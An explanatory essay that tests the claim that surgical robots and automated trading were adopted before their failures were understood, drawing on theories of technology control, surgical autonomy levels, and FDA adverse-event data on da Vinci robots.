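# Surgical robots and automated trading: were they deployed before their failures were understood?

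## What does the argument claim?

Surgical robots hold and move instruments inside a patient's body, usually while a surgeon steers them from a nearby console. In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares and other assets. Both technologies have been in ordinary use for twenty years or more. Critics say that hospitals and financial firms took them into wide use before anyone knew how they fail, or who gets hurt when they do.

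TruDi is a navigation device that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. After its maker added AI software, the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of malfunctions and injured patients, though such reports do not prove what caused the injuries. In August 2012, a trading program at the American brokerage Knight Capital began sending orders that nobody there intended. Staff took most of an hour to stop it, and the firm lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

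Critics who generalise from cases like these rely on three premises:

1. Hospitals and trading firms adopt a system widely before anyone knows its failure modes, meaning the particular ways in which it can go wrong.
2. Some failures hurt people who had no say in adopting it, and nobody learns how often or how badly until the system has been in use for some time.
3. Regulators build the oversight afterwards.

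The argument's conclusion is that surgical robots and automated trading were deployed before their failures were understood. It rests mostly on premises 1 and 2. Premise 3, if true, makes the problem worse, because nothing limits the damage in the meantime. All three premises are factual claims that could be true of one sector and false of the other. Premise 2, for instance, fits a surgical patient better than it fits Knight Capital, whose own shareholders took most of the loss. The conclusion also doesn't settle whether slower deployment would have been better, which depends on what patients and investors would have had instead.

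### Operating rooms and order books

A surgeon using a teleoperated robot watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the body and moves a pair of handles. A computer turns those movements into smaller, steadier movements of the instruments. The surgeon still makes every choice, so the robot has little autonomy, however much computing it does.

An automated machine carries out steps that a person fixed beforehand, such as cutting bone along a line the surgeon drew on a scan, while an autonomous machine determines its own next step when the situation changes. For example, an autonomous surgical robot might move its planned stitches because the tissue had shifted. Engineers rate surgical robots' autonomy on a scale from 0, where the surgeon controls every movement, to 5, where the robot performs the whole operation unaided.

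In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price, size or handling of orders with little or no human involvement. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, the program sends and cancels many orders within fractions of a second and holds what it buys only briefly. Even a simple program that follows fixed rules can send thousands of orders without human approval.

Those orders go to an exchange, which keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Suppose the book for some share holds 100 shares for sale at $10.00, 400 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.50. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares at once, at whatever price, takes all of them and pays $10,270. The last shares cost 5 per cent more than the first, though nothing about the company has changed. Traders would call this market illiquid, because people can't buy or sell a lot quickly without moving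 the price much.

Market makers supply much of the liquidity. These firms keep offers to both buy and sell in the order book and earn the small gap between the two prices. When trading looks dangerous, they can often withdraw their offers, and then an order of ordinary size moves the price much further.

Price changes also spread between markets. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set date, and some futures track an index of shares. If such a future falls below the value of the shares behind it, traders buy the future and sell the shares until the gap closes. Programs do this almost instantly, so a fall that starts in futures soon reaches shares.

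### Three lags

"Understanding" can mean knowing how a system breaks or knowing its overall effect on people. Rules are separate from both, and any of the three can come years before or after the others, so each has its own date.

| What lags | Date that ends the lag in surgery | Date that ends the lag in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of failure modes | Someone publishes how a fault arises, such as why an instrument moves unbidden | Investigators reconstruct how a program came to repeat an order |
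| Evidence of outcomes | A trial or a large patient register compares robotic with ordinary surgery | A study of market data measures the effect on other investors' costs and on price swings |
| Rules | A requirement that addresses the fault takes effect | A required safeguard takes effect, such as a pre-trade control (an automatic check that blocks a faulty order before it reaches the market) |

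The starting date matters as much. Premise 1 is about wide use, which may come a decade after first use. If a few hospitals tried a machine for ten years before the rest bought one, people had time to learn about its failures. A software update can introduce a new failure mode, which restarts the count. A manufacturer may also know of a fault long before it publishes anything. In that case the complaint should be about concealment or neglect, because calling it ignorance understates the manufacturer's responsibility.

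### The dilemma of control

The argument has a precursor in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know of or foresee them and be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what to change. By the time the harm is plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol.

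A technology is hard to change late because it becomes entrenched. Other technologies grow up around it and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that some people come to have an interest in keeping it. The article also argues that evidence of harm trails adoption partly because the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable buyers, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. A hospital can see at once that a robot attracts patients, but it is unlikely to notice a small rise in deaths five years after surgery unless someone looks for it.

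Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, but he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be detected quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and making a system's performance less sensitive to error.

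Croy found a flaw in the remedy. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. The remedy therefore still requires some ability to predict, which he thinks usually exists to a degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about hazards. A new technology often does harm through old mechanisms, because the chemical elements stay the same. An electrified instrument on a robot arm burns tissue much as a hand-held one does. This weakens premise 1 as a general law. Critics have to show that each failure mode was unknown, and the newness of the technology does not prove that.

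### The pacing problem

The lawyers and engineers behind the "pacing problem" worry mostly about law, whereas Collingridge worried about knowledge and control together. The phrase comes from a project at Arizona State University and the book that followed, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, Marchant argues that the gap is widening because computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower than they were a few decades ago.

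He also faults legislators for writing laws that assume the world won't change. For example, the US Congress tied deadlines for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically.

Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, argues that such a gap does damage because courts and regulators apply principles to facts, and if they misunderstand the facts they will apply even good principles badly. He also answers the objection that law could wait until a product nears the market. He says officials who follow a technology from early on learn it more easily and may still influence its design, whereas latecomers can find it "locked in", with other systems already built around it.

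This is useful evidence for premise 3, but it has little bearing on premise 1, since a regulator may understand a fault well and still lack a rule against it. The growth curves are also weaker support than they look, because faster chips do not show that hospitals bought robots quickly, let alone that they bought them without understanding how they could fail.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who has worked with Marchant, accepts the gap but rejects Collingridge's either/or. In *A Dangerous Master* (2015), the Carnegie Council talk that launched his book of the same name, he argued that every technology passes through inflection points, windows in which a small change of course leads to a very different outcome years later. One of his examples is the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody may patent human genes. He called for action in those windows because he expected technological disasters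 to increase sharply over the next twenty years, as societies relied on complex systems they poorly understood. He mentioned surgical robots only in passing, as a reason medicine is becoming more expensive: "Every hospital has to have a robotic surgery system now." This remark is about cost and competition and is not evidence of harm.

An earlier paper, Wallach (2011), listed what early governance would involve, including a pace of innovation that people can manage and a human or corporate agent who answers for any technology in use. In the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), he still held that development far outpaces ethical and legal oversight. His case is weakest on timing, because a window for action is much easier to identify afterwards than while it is open. The two successes he cites, the gene ruling and health authorities' preparations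 against bird flu and swine flu, are windows that people had already used. He also named some that he thought were only just opening, such as the pressure that intelligent robots put on wages and jobs.

### Complexity and tight coupling

All these writers think people eventually learn what they didn't know, though not without harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow is more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of a reactor core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, four things failed there. Three had failed before, and operators would have easily handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

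Perrow argues that small failures will eventually combine and get past the safeguards in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see directly. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow one another immediately and in a fixed order, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks everyone understands why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually fill in for an absent teacher. Perrow calls accidents that arise from both properties "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rarely they happen. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

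If he is right, testing will never reveal every way such a system can fail, and waiting until people understand it will not solve the problem. Designers would have to make it simpler or looser, or society would have to give it up.

The entry lists financial systems, hospitals and medical equipment among the theory's subjects, but the theory fits some of them better than others. Linked markets look tightly coupled because a fall in futures quickly reaches shares. An operation has more slack, because a surgeon can often stop, withdraw the robot and carry on by hand. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short note by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) on the book of the same name, says that health-care writers cite the theory less often than high-reliability theory, a more hopeful rival that stresses training and learning from experience.

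There are two reasons to be cautious about calling a trading loss or a surgical injury "normal". First, the entry itself attributes most accidents to preventable failures of a single component, and even Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes. Second, nuclear power, the theory's central case, has a better record than the theory suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island at zero and credits layered safeguards and a small number of competent operators. Hospitals and trading firms far outnumber reactor operators, so the same reassurance may not apply to them.

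### Two kinds of speed

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020), treats speed as a legal problem in itself. He argues that a lawful act can become troublesome because a machine does it faster. Divorce records were public for generations, but few people looked at them because they were on paper in one office. Computers made the records searchable and ended that practical privacy, although the law had not changed. Similarly, the rules for human brokers in theory cover their algorithms too, but an algorithm can disrupt or manipulate a market at a speed the rules were not designed for.

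One response is to slow the machines down, for example with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit. Chesterman warns that this could remove much of what makes the systems valuable. He also doubts that it can last, because he thinks the growth of processing power is unlikely to be slowed or stopped soon. He expects regulators to need new rules, new institutions and some AI of their own. In 2020 he thought circuit breakers "unlikely" to solve all the problems of fast AI systems. He is firmer in *Speed*, a chapter of his book on regulating AI (Chesterman, 2021), where he writes that such measures will not solve them all.

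He specifies that he means the speed of processing, not the speed of innovation, but much of the wider argument conflates the two. Marchant's growth curves and Wallach's inflection points concern how quickly a technology develops and spreads, while tight coupling concerns how quickly a system acts once it is switched on. For example, a teleoperated robot could reach every hospital in a country within a few years and still move no faster than a surgeon's hand. A trading program may lose a fortune before anyone can intervene, even if it has run for a decade and its behavior is well documented.

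The two fields therefore need different safeguards. Trials and staged approval slow adoption and give researchers time to gather evidence about patients, but they don't help a trader who has two seconds to react. That trader needs pre-trade controls and a kill switch, which cancels a program's open orders and stops it from sending more. A surgeon can stop a robot at once, but that doesn't protect patients from a slightly worse survival rate that nobody has yet measured.

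## How much do surgical and trading systems do on their own, and how fast did they spread?

Most surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves them, while trading programs routinely send orders that no person has looked at. The critics' first premise therefore covers two very different kinds of system.

### Six levels, and some disputed borders

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the 0-to-5 scale of surgical autonomy in *Science Robotics* in 2017. It condenses a more detailed way of describing medical equipment. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that an international technical report separates four jobs: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Broadly, a machine ranks higher as it takes over more of these jobs from the surgeon.

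| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon makes every movement and the robot follows | da Vinci (Intuitive), for many kinds of keyhole surgery |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon moves the tool, and the robot guides or restrains it | Mako (Stryker), whose arm resists when a surgeon pushes the cutting tool outside the planned area of bone |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs one task that the surgeon has specified and started | AquaBeam (Procept BioRobotics), which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
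| 3, conditional autonomy | Software draws up a plan for the individual patient, the surgeon approves it and the robot carries it out | TSolution One (Think Surgical), which mills bone for hip and knee replacements |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | No agreed example |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation unaided | None |

Researchers place some of these systems at different levels. Yang's group put a robot that only copies and scales down the surgeon's hand movements at level 0, but several later papers start their scales at 1 and put the da Vinci there. They differ only in labelling, since everyone agrees that the surgeon controls the robot.

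The dispute over level 4 has more substance. Yang's level 4 requires the machine to make medical decisions. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, assigns that level to laser eye surgery and to robots that mill bone, because the machine cuts while the surgeon watches. But the surgeon sets the laser's parameters or approves the bone plan beforehand, and the machine then runs a programmed sequence without making any medical decision, so it is automated rather than autonomous.

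### What American regulators have cleared

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched 37,981 records for every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, and found 49. On a scale of autonomy that starts at level 1, they put 42 of the robots at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The level 3 robots mill bone, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants.

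In the review, new level 2 robots have appeared since 2017, but the last new level 3 robot arrived in 2015, so there has been no rapid move to higher levels of autonomy. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that a surgeon must continuously control them. Lee and colleagues think this description no longer fits machines that plan and carry out part of an operation.

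They also found that clinical testing data accompanied the clearance of all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. So the robots with the least autonomy, which are by far the most numerous, were the least likely to have evidence from patients when they were cleared. This gives the critics some support on premise 2, though plenty of data may have been collected since then on the robots cleared without it.

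These counts need caution because a single researcher screened the records and because the review counts robot models rather than operations. A hair-transplant robot therefore counts as much as the da Vinci, which surgeons use millions of times a year. Surgeon-controlled robots would look even more dominant in a count of operations.

### The spread of the da Vinci

Intuitive treated its first patient in 1997, according to *From the Desk of Dave Rosa, CEO*. The FDA cleared its da Vinci robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000. By the end of 2025, surgeons had used the robot on more than 20 million patients, and they performed more than 3.1 million procedures with it in 2025 alone, the company reported in *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026).

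About 15 per cent of all da Vinci operations thus took place in a single year, more than 25 years after the first operation. Intuitive's count of installed systems also rose, from 8,606 at the end of 2023 to 9,902 a year later. Intuitive (2026) reported about 16 per cent more procedures in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. At that rate, the annual total would double in under five years.

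Even so, robots have not displaced ordinary keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon holds long instruments by hand. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a national sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, in which surgeons used robots in 24.2 per cent of minimally invasive abdominal operations. The share has probably risen since, given the growth in procedures.

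This history fits poorly with a simple version of premise 1. The da Vinci reached most of its patients gradually, and there were many years for a fault in its basic design to be found. But the da Vinci is a family of machines. Of the 493 systems that Intuitive placed in the last quarter of 2024, 174 were the da Vinci 5, its newest model. In the first quarter of 2026, the da Vinci 5 made up 232 of 431, more than half. The features new to that model have a much shorter record than the da Vinci line as a whole, and hospitals are adopting it much faster than they adopted the original.

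### SRT-H: instructions in words

Research robots do far more on their own. The best-known recent example is SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), which a team from Johns Hopkins and Stanford universities built on da Vinci hardware. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the robot perform the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year.

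SRT-H consists of two learned programs, which engineers call policies. A policy takes in what the robot's cameras see and puts out the next thing to do. The two work together like this:

1. The high-level policy produces a task instruction in ordinary language, such as to grab the gallbladder. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that marks whether a correction is needed.
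2. If the flag is off, the task instruction goes to the low-level policy. If the flag is on, the corrective instruction goes there instead.
3. The low-level policy turns that one instruction into a path for the instruments to follow.
4. The high-level policy looks at the new camera images and issues its next instruction.

Plain language links the two policies, so a person can also take the planner's place and tell the robot what to do.

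The training data for *SRT-H* (2025) had to include mistakes. According to the project page, the team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the operator deliberately caused a problem, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. The researchers kept those recordings separate and trained the system on them with the correction flag switched on.

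Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long procedure. The part that SRT-H performed has 17 tasks, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. As an invented example, suppose a robot completes each task correctly 98 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and any unrepaired error ruins the operation. Without repairs, it would complete all 17 tasks about 71 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 17). If it could notice and repair four out of five errors, the failure rate per task would drop from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and it would complete all 17 about 93 per cent of the time. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once and the high-level policy redirects it to one of them.

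The team then ran SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed the task on all eight, though more slowly than a surgeon would. Nobody steered or corrected the instruments, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions "only routine help from humans". The robot also worked when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood.

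Kim and colleagues fairly call this "step-level autonomy", since the robot performed one step of an operation, on organs outside the body. Eight successes are too few to rule out even fairly common failures. The task was also easier than live surgery because the organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and there was no animal to keep alive.

### Tests in living animals

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins reported that an older robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), had sewn together two ends of intestine in living pigs. TechRound, a technology news site, reported that there were four pigs. STAR needed marked tissue, a tightly controlled setting and a plan made in advance. SRT-H needed none of these, but it operated on gallbladders from dead animals.

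Several teams have since tried to close that gap. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained a policy in a simulator and used it in a live animal to hold tissue aside, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel. These are an assistant's jobs, and the researchers describe the robot as a possible "third hand" for the surgeon.

The Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot made a bolder claim in December 2025. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* reported that the company's Toumai robot had operated on the bile duct of a 30 kg pig. According to Firstpost, the robot got 88 per cent of the steps right at the first attempt and corrected the rest. The evidence is the company's own statement about one animal, so it deserves less weight than the university experiments.

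In September 2026, Yee and colleagues, some of whom work for a robotics company, described the most informative test so far, a modest one in which a policy removed the appendix from living rabbits. They trained the policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four other rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. It controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds per animal, from approaching the appendix to cutting through it with an electrically heated instrument. It succeeded in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

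The surgeon had placed the instruments and could take back control at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to enter the current phase of the operation for the policy. The team had built a program to recognise the phase from video, but with the camera used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6 per cent of the time. Partly for this reason, the researchers do not claim full autonomy.

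The team's simulator runs bear directly on premise 1. Developers often judge a policy by how closely its movements match recorded human ones. The team compared versions of its policy, retraining more of a ready-made vision model in some than in others. With more retraining, the match to human movements improved, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry hole rose from 6 to 69 per cent. Each version had only 16 runs, but the trend is hard to attribute to chance. A developer who relied on the match to human movements would have picked one of the most dangerous versions. The team avoided this by testing whole procedures in simulation, and when the version it chose operated on the rabbits, the instruments never strayed by more than 0.84 mm.

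*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical investigation of autonomous surgical AI in humans. A surgeon was in charge of the robots behind some headlines that suggest otherwise. The humanoid robots that UC San Diego announced in July 2026 were controlled remotely and used on animals. The cataract robot described in ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* uses AI to identify tissue inside the eye and guide its arms, but a surgeon operated it in its first human trial.

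The US government is now paying to speed up the development of surgical robots. In August 2026, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, committed up to $175.3 million over five years to seven teams. Four are building robots to reach blood clots in the brain and remove them, a fifth is building a shared simulator to test those robots, and the other two are working on tiny robots that travel through the body. ARPA-H wants to widen access to clot removal because only about 12 per cent of the Americans who need the procedure get it, and half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced centre.

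The agency expects the teams to show some autonomy on a laboratory model after two years. After five years, they must demonstrate a fully autonomous procedure in a realistic model, an animal or a human cadaver. A team can therefore meet every deadline through 2031 without treating a living patient.

### Trading left the floor within a few years

Trading programs passed this stage long ago. Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most of its trading by hand, although its rival Nasdaq already ran largely on computers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the average time the New York exchange took to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, its share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1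 to 25.1 per cent, as orders went to competing electronic markets.

Regulation helped cause this. In 2005 the SEC adopted a rule that generally stopped markets from ignoring better prices displayed elsewhere. The rule protected only prices at which a computer could trade immediately, so exchanges that relied on people to answer orders risked losing business.

High-frequency trading developed in these faster markets. In 2010, the SEC wrote that estimates of its share of American share trading were typically 50 per cent or higher. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, put it at roughly 55 per cent in 2016, with about 40 per cent in Europe. The 2016 figure is now a decade old, and the small difference between the two American numbers means little because there is no agreed definition of high-frequency trading. In a 2014 study, the European Securities and Markets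 Authority put the share of value traded at 24 per cent when it counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, and at 43 per cent when it counted all trading that met a test of how quickly orders were changed or cancelled.

All these figures understate how much trading is automated, because they leave out slower programs that also choose and send orders. For example, a pension fund manager may decide to sell a million shares by the end of the day. A program then splits the sale into thousands of small orders and chooses when to send each one, at what price and to which exchange. A market maker's program has more freedom, since it also decides what prices to offer and when to withdraw them. Staff choose the strategy and limit how much the program may hold, but it sends orders too quickly for them to approve each one.

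Of the four jobs, the market maker's program generates the options, selects one and executes it, and it shares the monitoring with people. The closest surgical equivalent, SRT-H, has operated only on dead tissue. Autonomous trading is routine, while soft-tissue surgery in which a robot chooses its own next move is still experimental.

The criticism that hospitals deployed robots too early can therefore apply only to machines that surgeons steer. Failures of experimental robots aren't evidence for it, because no hospital has deployed those robots. The da Vinci's long record also doesn't show that its autonomous successors will be safe, because a surgeon made the decisions in all those operations.

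## How have surgical robots and surgical software malfunctioned?

Most public knowledge of malfunctions in American operating rooms comes from MAUDE, the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Each entry is an adverse event report, in which someone states that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed while it was in use. These reports are good evidence of how a device can fail, but they don't provide a reliable failure rate.

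### How a report reaches the FDA

A hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have contributed to a patient's death, and must tell the manufacturer if it may have contributed to a serious injury. It need not report an instrument that breaks without harming anyone. Manufacturers must in turn report to the FDA. Doctors and patients may also report to the agency directly, though few do. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) found in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* that manufacturers and distributors, the companies whose products may have failed, filed about 98 per cent of the reports on surgical robots between 2000 and 2013.

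MAUDE alone can't provide a reliable failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of operations. Many failures go unreported. Several reports may describe one incident, and a single summary report may cover many incidents. The database may also lack reports that manufacturers filed under special exemptions before June 2019. Operations that go well aren't reported, so the number of operations has to come from another source.

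A report does not prove that the robot caused the harm. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* describes a patient who died after the surgeon misread the anatomy and cut an artery. The death entered the database as a da Vinci report, although the summary mentions no fault in the robot.

The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using the database's reports to calculate adverse event rates, track them over time or compare devices. Researchers still do all three, usually using the manufacturer's own figures for the number of operations.

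The FDA is replacing MAUDE. In March 2026 it announced a single platform for reports on everything it regulates and planned to move medical devices to it in May. However, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old database. The new platform should publish reports sooner, but the announcement does not mention a count of operations.

### The first fourteen years

Alemzadeh's team wrote a program that searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records for reports about robots used in keyhole surgery. It sorted the free-text descriptions by specialty, malfunction and the surgical team's response, and the researchers checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, or about six reports per 1,000 operations.

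Alemzadeh and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher. Hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in 3 per cent of operations on average, about six times the rate in MAUDE.

Robotic surgery does not appear to have become more dangerous over time. When injuries and deaths are sorted by the date of the operation, the rate stayed near 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 on. The number of reports per year grew about 32-fold after 2006, while operations grew only tenfold, but two-thirds of all the injury reports reached the FDA in 2013 alone. The manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Many of the 2013 reports must therefore have concerned earlier operations. This gives some support to premise 2, since injuries evidently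 took years to enter the record.

Only five of the reports on the 144 deaths mention a malfunction. The researchers read each of the 86 death reports from before 2013. The people who filed them had attributed 43 of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, ten to the patient's medical history and six to mistakes by staff. The other 27 reports gave too little information to identify a cause, so malfunctions may have played a part in some of those deaths.

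Death reports were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (52.2 against 5.7 per 100,000 operations). Surgeons in the first group were also three times as likely to abandon the robot and finish another way. The difference in injuries was much smaller and could be due to chance. This does not show that the robot itself is more dangerous in the first group, because those operations are riskier with or without a robot. Surgeons also had less practice doing them robotically, since gynaecology and urology made up 86 per cent of robotic surgery. The researchers had no direct count of heart, chest, head and neck operations, so they assumed that every operation outside the other specialties belonged to that group.

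### What breaks, and how

The team identified five main kinds of malfunction. One report can fall under several of them. "Converted" means the surgeon finished the operation without the robot.

| Failure mode, 2000–2013 | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fall into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
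| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss of video or a poor picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

Another 5,092 reports, almost half the total, fit none of these categories. They include faults in power supplies, as well as damaged cables that caused no further trouble.

**Broken parts.** A da Vinci instrument ends in a tiny wrist. Motors outside the body turn it by pulling on thin cables. These small parts can snap under load or burn when the instrument carries current, and fragments can drop into the body. The surgical team then has to stop and look for them. In an earlier study that Alemzadeh and colleagues cite, half of 565 reports about da Vinci instruments concerned the wrist or tip.

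**Arcing.** Some instruments use an electric current to cut tissue or seal blood vessels. An insulating cover is supposed to keep the current at the tip, but if the cover is torn or has a hole, the current can jump sideways and burn nearby tissue, possibly outside the camera's view. About 17 per cent of arcing reports were injury reports, the highest share of the five. A burn to the bowel may not become obvious until after surgery. MDLinx's *da Vinci robotic surgical device allegedly caused fatal intestinal burns, claims lawsuit* describes a widower's 2023 lawsuit against Intuitive, in which he alleged that the company knew of flaws in the robot that led to his wife's death.

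**Unintended movement.** A teleoperated robot continually measures the positions of the surgeon's handles and its own joints, and drives its motors to make the two match. A faulty sensor, motor, brake or line of code can make the robot move in ways the surgeon didn't intend. A 2026 notice on Beudamed, a site that lists device recalls, describes a pin that could stop a brake from engaging if the robot's supporting column failed. The arm might then move uncontrolled and crush or cut tissue. It is hard to say how common such movements are, because the 1,078 reports in the table also cover instruments that would not open or close or that the robot failed to recognise, and the study doesn't separate them.

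If the camera, a cable or the display fails, the surgeon at the console loses video and can no longer work safely. Surgeons switched to a non-robotic method in more than half of the operations in which this happened and postponed about a third.

**Shutdown.** The robot checks itself continually and stops when it detects a fault it cannot correct. Staff can clear some errors by restarting it, but after others it cannot be used for the rest of the operation. A shutdown is therefore often a safeguard working as intended, though the patient may spend longer under anaesthetic or need a larger cut. System errors and video problems together account for only 7.4 per cent of all reports but nearly 60 per cent of conversions to surgery without the robot.

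Injuries often had more than one cause. In one chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that staff could not clear. Instead of switching to another method, the surgeon kept going by moving the camera by hand. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide that held the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers also blamed poor training in handling such errors. Small failures combined here much as Perrow describes, although the surgeon had time to switch methods.

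Researchers identified the most common faults fairly early. A review of reports from 2006 and 2007 linked most of them to broken instrument tips or failures in the parts that carry current. Most of the da Vinci's 20 million operations came later. Premise 1 therefore fits poorly with the robot's basic mechanical and electrical faults, which people knew about and which kept happening.

### The record since 2015

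Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, repeated the analysis for January 2015 to June 2025 and found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million operations. The figures in the older column below are the totals from Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by their number of operations.

| Per 100,000 operations | 2000–2013 | 2015 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
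| All reports | 609 | 420 |
| Injuries | 80 | 55 |
| Deaths | 8 | 3 |
| Conversions | 45 | 22 |

Every rate fell, the last two by half or more. Better instruments and more experienced surgeons could explain the drop, but some of it may come from including operations whose failures are never reported to the FDA. The older study counted only American operations. The newer figure of 15.9 million is so close to Intuitive's worldwide total that it probably covers the whole world, and hospitals outside the United States have less reason to make sure the FDA learns of a fault.

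Hsieh and Huang also compared models. Reported injuries were about 30 times as frequent with the da Vinci SP, which works through a single cut, as with the more common X and Xi models. Deaths were about six times as frequent. The FDA warns against such comparisons, and surgeons use the SP on a different mix of patients. Deaths are less likely than injuries to go unreported, so the sixfold figure is probably less distorted. A sixfold difference is still large enough to deserve a proper study, and an average over all da Vinci models would hide it.

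The robot's own log is a better source for machine faults. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, reports a conference talk by the Milan urologist Marco Paciotti, who used Intuitive's data on all 1,835,192 operations with X and Xi robots in 2022. The robot raised at least one alert in 2.45 per cent of them, or about 45,000. Surgeons abandoned 0.07 per cent of the operations and converted another 0.05 per cent to a different surgical method. The combined rate, about 120 per 100,000, is five times the figure that Hsieh and Huang got from MAUDE. The two sources cover different years and may define an abandoned operation differently, but the gap suggests that MAUDE misses most interruptions.

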